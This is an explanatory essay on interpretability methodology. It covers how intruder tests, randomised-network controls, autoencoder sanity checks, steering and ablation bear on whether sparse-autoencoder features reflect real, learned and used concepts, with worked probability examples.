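The shared property may also be just a word. According to *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026), 18% to 36% of the features that are active on words with several meanings respond to the written word, whatever it means in context. One of them is labelled "intensifying adjectives" on Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of features, but it fires on 232 unrelated words without distinguishing their senses. If a feature fires on "bank" in every sense, four passages about money with "bank" highlighted will still look coherent. Testing it on a passage about a river bank would show that it responds to the word and not to finance. The paper sensibly recommends checking whether a feature's strongest examples share a word and, if they do, testing whether the feature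 separates the word's senses.

### A feature with two themes

Suppose a feature fires equally often on recipes and tax law, and the intruders are football reports. Each trial shows four of the feature's exemplars, drawn at random. An ideal rater recognises every theme and looks for the item whose theme no other item shares. If there are several such items, she guesses among them.

The four exemplars can come from the two themes in 2⁴ = 16 equally likely sequences.

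| Exemplars in the trial | Sequences | Items without a partner | Chance of finding the intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four on one theme | 2 | The intruder | 1 |
| Three on one theme, one on the other | 8 | The intruder and one exemplar | 1/2 |
| Two on each theme | 6 | The intruder | 1 |

Her expected score is

(2 × 1 + 8 × 1/2 + 6 × 1)/16 = 12/16 = 75%

With three equally common themes there are 3⁴ = 81 sequences. In 3 of them all four exemplars share a theme, and in 18 they form two pairs, so she always finds the intruder. In 24 sequences, three exemplars share a theme and one is alone, which leaves her a choice of two items. In the other 36, two exemplars share a theme and the other two are each alone, which leaves a choice of three. Her expected score is

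(3 + 18 + 24/2 + 36/3)/81 = 45/81 = 56%

The same counting gives 46% for four themes and 29% for ten.

The 75% score for two themes is higher than the 64% average that Paulo and Belrose found for real features. It is also the lowest score an ideal rater can get on any two-theme feature. If 90% of the exemplars are recipes and 10% are tax law, the ideal rater scores 85%. Real raters would do worse, since some would be confused by seeing two pairs and an odd item. So a real score of 70% could come from one slightly vague theme or from two clear ones.

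Recipes and tax law might belong to a broader theme, such as "rules to follow". The tester can check this with other examples of that theme. If furniture instructions and the rules of chess don't activate the feature, it probably has two themes.

### Designs that reveal a second theme

Showing more exemplars makes the problem worse. With eight exemplars from two themes, the ideal rater is unsure only when seven share one theme and the eighth has the other, and her score rises to 97%. A 2AFC task with many reference images can hide the second theme completely, because the new image only has to resemble one of the two groups. Descriptions don't solve the problem either. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) points out that a long enough description can list several unrelated triggers, so a feature with five concepts can score as well as a feature with one.

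The pattern of answers is more informative than the average score. If several raters answer the same trials, a feature with two equally common themes should produce two kinds of trial. In about half, nearly everyone finds the intruder, and in the rest, the raters split between the intruder and one particular exemplar. A feature with a single vague theme should produce errors spread over more trials and more items.

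A simple alternative is to show two exemplars and ask whether they belong together. For a feature with *n* equally common themes, an ideal rater says yes to 1/*n* of the pairs, so a two-theme feature gets 50% and a one-theme feature gets 100%. The test should also include pairs of an exemplar and an outside item, because otherwise a rater who always said yes would make every feature look monosemantic.

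Testers can also ask participants directly how many concepts they see. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), participants looked for the odd one out among images and then said whether the rest showed one, two, or three or more concepts. The researchers counted any answer above one as polysemantic. They excluded participants who found fewer than 72% of the outliers, which is a reasonable guard against carelessness. But polysemantic neurons make outliers harder to find, so this cutoff can also exclude attentive people who happened to see many such neurons.

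*MonoQPM* (2026) tests for a second theme without raters. It uses photographs of birds and cars, which are assumed to share no concepts except colour. Cars of one model come in many colours, so colour helps little in recognising them. If the classifier uses the same feature to recognise both a bird species and a car model, the feature almost certainly covers at least two concepts. Researchers could do something similar with two text collections that have little in common, though it is harder to be sure that two kinds of text share no concepts.

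### Themes in networks that learned nothing

A coherent feature of a trained network seems to be something the network learned. Researchers can check this by repeating the analysis on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared trained models from Pythia, a family of open language models, with versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. (A transformer is the kind of network behind most current language models.) They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of both versions and sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. They then used Llama 3.1 70B to describe the features and take the fuzzing test.

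The trained and randomised versions of the largest model, which has 6.9 billion parameters, had overlapping scores. The gap was wider for smaller models, and Heap and colleagues note that Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that such scores distinguished trained from random single-layer networks.

Heap and colleagues ran a further control that helps explain the result. They gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, and the scores fell almost to chance. With random weights alone, "Tuesday" still enters the network as the same vector every time, so the activations it causes tend to be alike and an autoencoder can find a feature for it. The features of randomised networks did tend to fire on one or a few different tokens, while those of trained networks became less tied to single tokens in later layers.

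The same argument works for themes in general, at least in a simple case. Suppose each input *x* is already a mixture of a few active themes, *x* = *Dz* + noise, where *z* lists how active each theme is. Multiplying by a random weight matrix *W* gives

*Wx* = (*WD*)*z* + *W* · noise

The list *z* hasn't changed, and the themes now point in the directions *WD*. An autoencoder could recover them, even though they came from the text, not from anything the network learned. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks can make activations sparser than the inputs, and they leave open which effect matters more.

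Heap and colleagues didn't run intruder trials. However, fuzzing scores tracked human intruder scores closely in Paulo and Belrose's study, and four passages with "Tuesday" highlighted would make an easy trial whether or not the network was trained. Random networks would therefore probably get high intruder scores too. Heap and colleagues don't claim that autoencoders find nothing extra in trained networks, only that average scores don't reveal it.

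Looking at particular themes gives a clearer answer. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) trained autoencoders on ESM-2, a protein language model, and compared their features with annotations in the Swiss-Prot protein database. Up to 2,548 features per layer matched a biological concept, such as a binding site. When the model's weights were shuffled, no features matched such concepts, but hundreds still responded to individual amino acids. This is good evidence that the binding-site features depend on training. It also weakens the evidence from Jedryszek and Crook's high intruder scores for Boltz-1, because their judge relied mostly on amino-acid identity, a kind of theme that survived shuffling in ESM-2. Boltz-1 is a different network, so the proper control would be a shuffled copy of it.

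A "Tuesday" feature in a trained network would probably score high whether or not it was learned. To make the score informative, a tester can run the same trials on a randomised copy of the network and report both results, or use intruders that contain the same highlighted word as the other examples.

### Random parts in the autoencoder

The autoencoder can also create an impression of structure. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and set parts of the autoencoder to random values. In one version, the directions it uses to rebuild activations stayed fixed at those values. In another, they could move only slightly from them. On an automatic interpretability test with a maximum score of 1, these baselines scored 0.87 and fully trained autoencoders scored 0.90.

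The limit was a cosine of 0.8 with the starting direction, so up to 36% of a direction's squared length could change (1 − 0.8²), which is more than "slightly" suggests. Both versions also still trained the part that determines when a feature fires, so a feature could come to fire on coherent sets of passages even if its direction in the dictionary was arbitrary. Raters see only when a feature fires, so an intruder test would not distinguish such a feature from one with a meaningful direction. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the network stores the theme along that direction.

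Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features. In their more realistic setting, four kinds of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

### Whether the network uses the feature

Exemplars are correlational evidence. They show which inputs a feature activates on, and they would look the same if every later layer ignored the feature. Liu and Deng make this criticism of all interpretation based on activating examples, and Jedryszek and Crook accept it for their own results. Their features for zinc-binding sites are associated with real biology, but only an intervention could show whether Boltz-1 uses them.

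Two common interventions are ablation and steering. Ablation sets a feature to zero to see how the output changes. Steering adds the feature's direction to the activations while the model generates text, to see whether the text moves towards the feature's theme.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, steered Gemma 2 with a feature that fires on the word "primary" and calculated two scores for it. The input score is the share of its strongest activating tokens that are also among the 20 tokens its direction promotes most in the output. The output score measures how much amplifying the feature raises the probability of those promoted tokens. The feature scored 0.82 on input and almost exactly zero on output. Raters would surely find it coherent, since its strongest exemplars are passages with the same word highlighted.

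Steering with this feature failed. At medium strength, the model continued "She saw a" with a teacher who taught the woman's son, which Arad and colleagues counted as no effect. At high strength, it kept repeating "school". A model might write roughly that after the word "primary", so later layers apparently do read the feature, as a record of the input. Anyone who claims that a network uses a feature therefore has to state what the network uses it for. This feature may help the model process the word "primary" without being able to make the model write about primary things.

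Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of two sizes of Gemma 2. Features in the first half of each network tended to have high input scores but output scores near zero. In the last third the reverse was true, and few features scored high on both.

Other studies support the same conclusion. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 autoencoders on three language models and compared their interpretability and steering scores. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.30, with an interval of 0.16 to 0.42. In about 65% of pairs, the more interpretable autoencoder also steered better, compared with the 50% expected if there were no relationship. The relationship disappeared when they considered only the features that steered best. Their interpretability score depends on descriptions, and they compared whole dictionaries,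 so the result is weak evidence about whether a given coherent feature will steer. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on finding features, several agents found features that separated texts almost perfectly, but very few of these steered reliably.

Some coherent features pass a causal test. In each layer, Liu and Deng switched off 100 features whose associated tokens formed a clear group. They compared each with switching off a feature of similar size that fired at the same position but had no clear group. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model, removing the coherent feature changed the model's score for its main token more. They tested each feature on the prompt that activated it most, where the effect should be near its largest, so the effect on ordinary text could be much smaller.

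If ablating a feature has no effect, that is weaker evidence than it seems that the model doesn't use the feature. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the features behind a chatbot's personas, argues that a model often has the same information at several tokens, each with its own features, so it can recover the information from one feature when another is removed. The study instead steered features in both directions and counted an effect only if it appeared both with and without random sampling of words.

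### Why a low score does not rule out a concept

Conversely, raters' failure to find the intruder doesn't show that there is no concept, because raters often can't see every concept in the excerpts they are given. Paulo and Belrose make a more careful claim, that features scoring at chance are probably "uninterpretable just by looking at activating contexts".

Raters may lack the knowledge needed to recognize a concept. Simon and Zou describe a feature that fires on two positions in tyrosine recombinases, enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. It had perfect precision on the 45 such enzymes in their test set, but most people would see only strings of letters with a few marks. The zinc feature that Jedryszek and Crook's judge scored at 42% is a similar case. It and three other zinc features fired on histidines and cysteines at zinc-binding sites 6 to 13 times as often as on those amino acids in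 general. The judge may have missed the theme because it was checking for one repeated letter.

The theme may also lie outside the excerpt. Simon and Zou found some features that fire on amino acids that are close together in the folded protein but can be far apart in the chain. A window of 33 consecutive amino acids can't show this, so even a biologist might fail such a trial. Showing the folded structure would give raters a fair chance.

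Other features are easier to understand by their effect on the output. Arad and colleagues found one that promotes "hair" and related words. Its input score was zero, meaning that none of the tokens that activated it most strongly were among the words it promotes. But steering with it at the right strength made the model write fluently about a girl whose hair was a mess. Raters might still spot a theme if the highlighted words tend to come just before "hair", as in "her long blond". If the connection is less obvious, a tester can run word intrusion on the tokens the feature promotes.

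Some features may affect the output only through other parts of the network. Liu and Deng looked for features that strongly influence where the next layer's attention goes, meaning which earlier tokens the model draws on at each position. Switching off a feature that directs attention typically changed the relevant attention at least 43 times as much as switching off a comparison feature. For features that attract attention, the change was typically at least 9 times as large. In the Gemma models, features without a clear group of tokens had the strongest attention roles more often than features with one. Liu and Deng didn't measure intruder scores, so some of these features may look coherent in context, but there is no reason to expect all of them to.

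A feature with several clear themes can still get a low score. For example, an ideal rater scores 29% on the ten-theme feature. Faulty judges and intruders that belong to the concept can also lower the score.

How much a failure should count against a feature depends on how often raters recognise real themes. Suppose 70% of a dictionary's features have a theme, raters pass 85% of these, and 3% of the features without a theme pass by luck. Failed features with a theme then make up 10.5% of the dictionary (0.70 × 0.15), and failed features without one make up 29.1% (0.30 × 0.97). A failure therefore lowers the probability that a feature has a theme from 70% to about 27%, which is substantial evidence against a theme. But if raters recognise only 40% of the themes, as might happen with proteins, a failure lowers the probability only to 59%, which is a poor reason to discard the feature.
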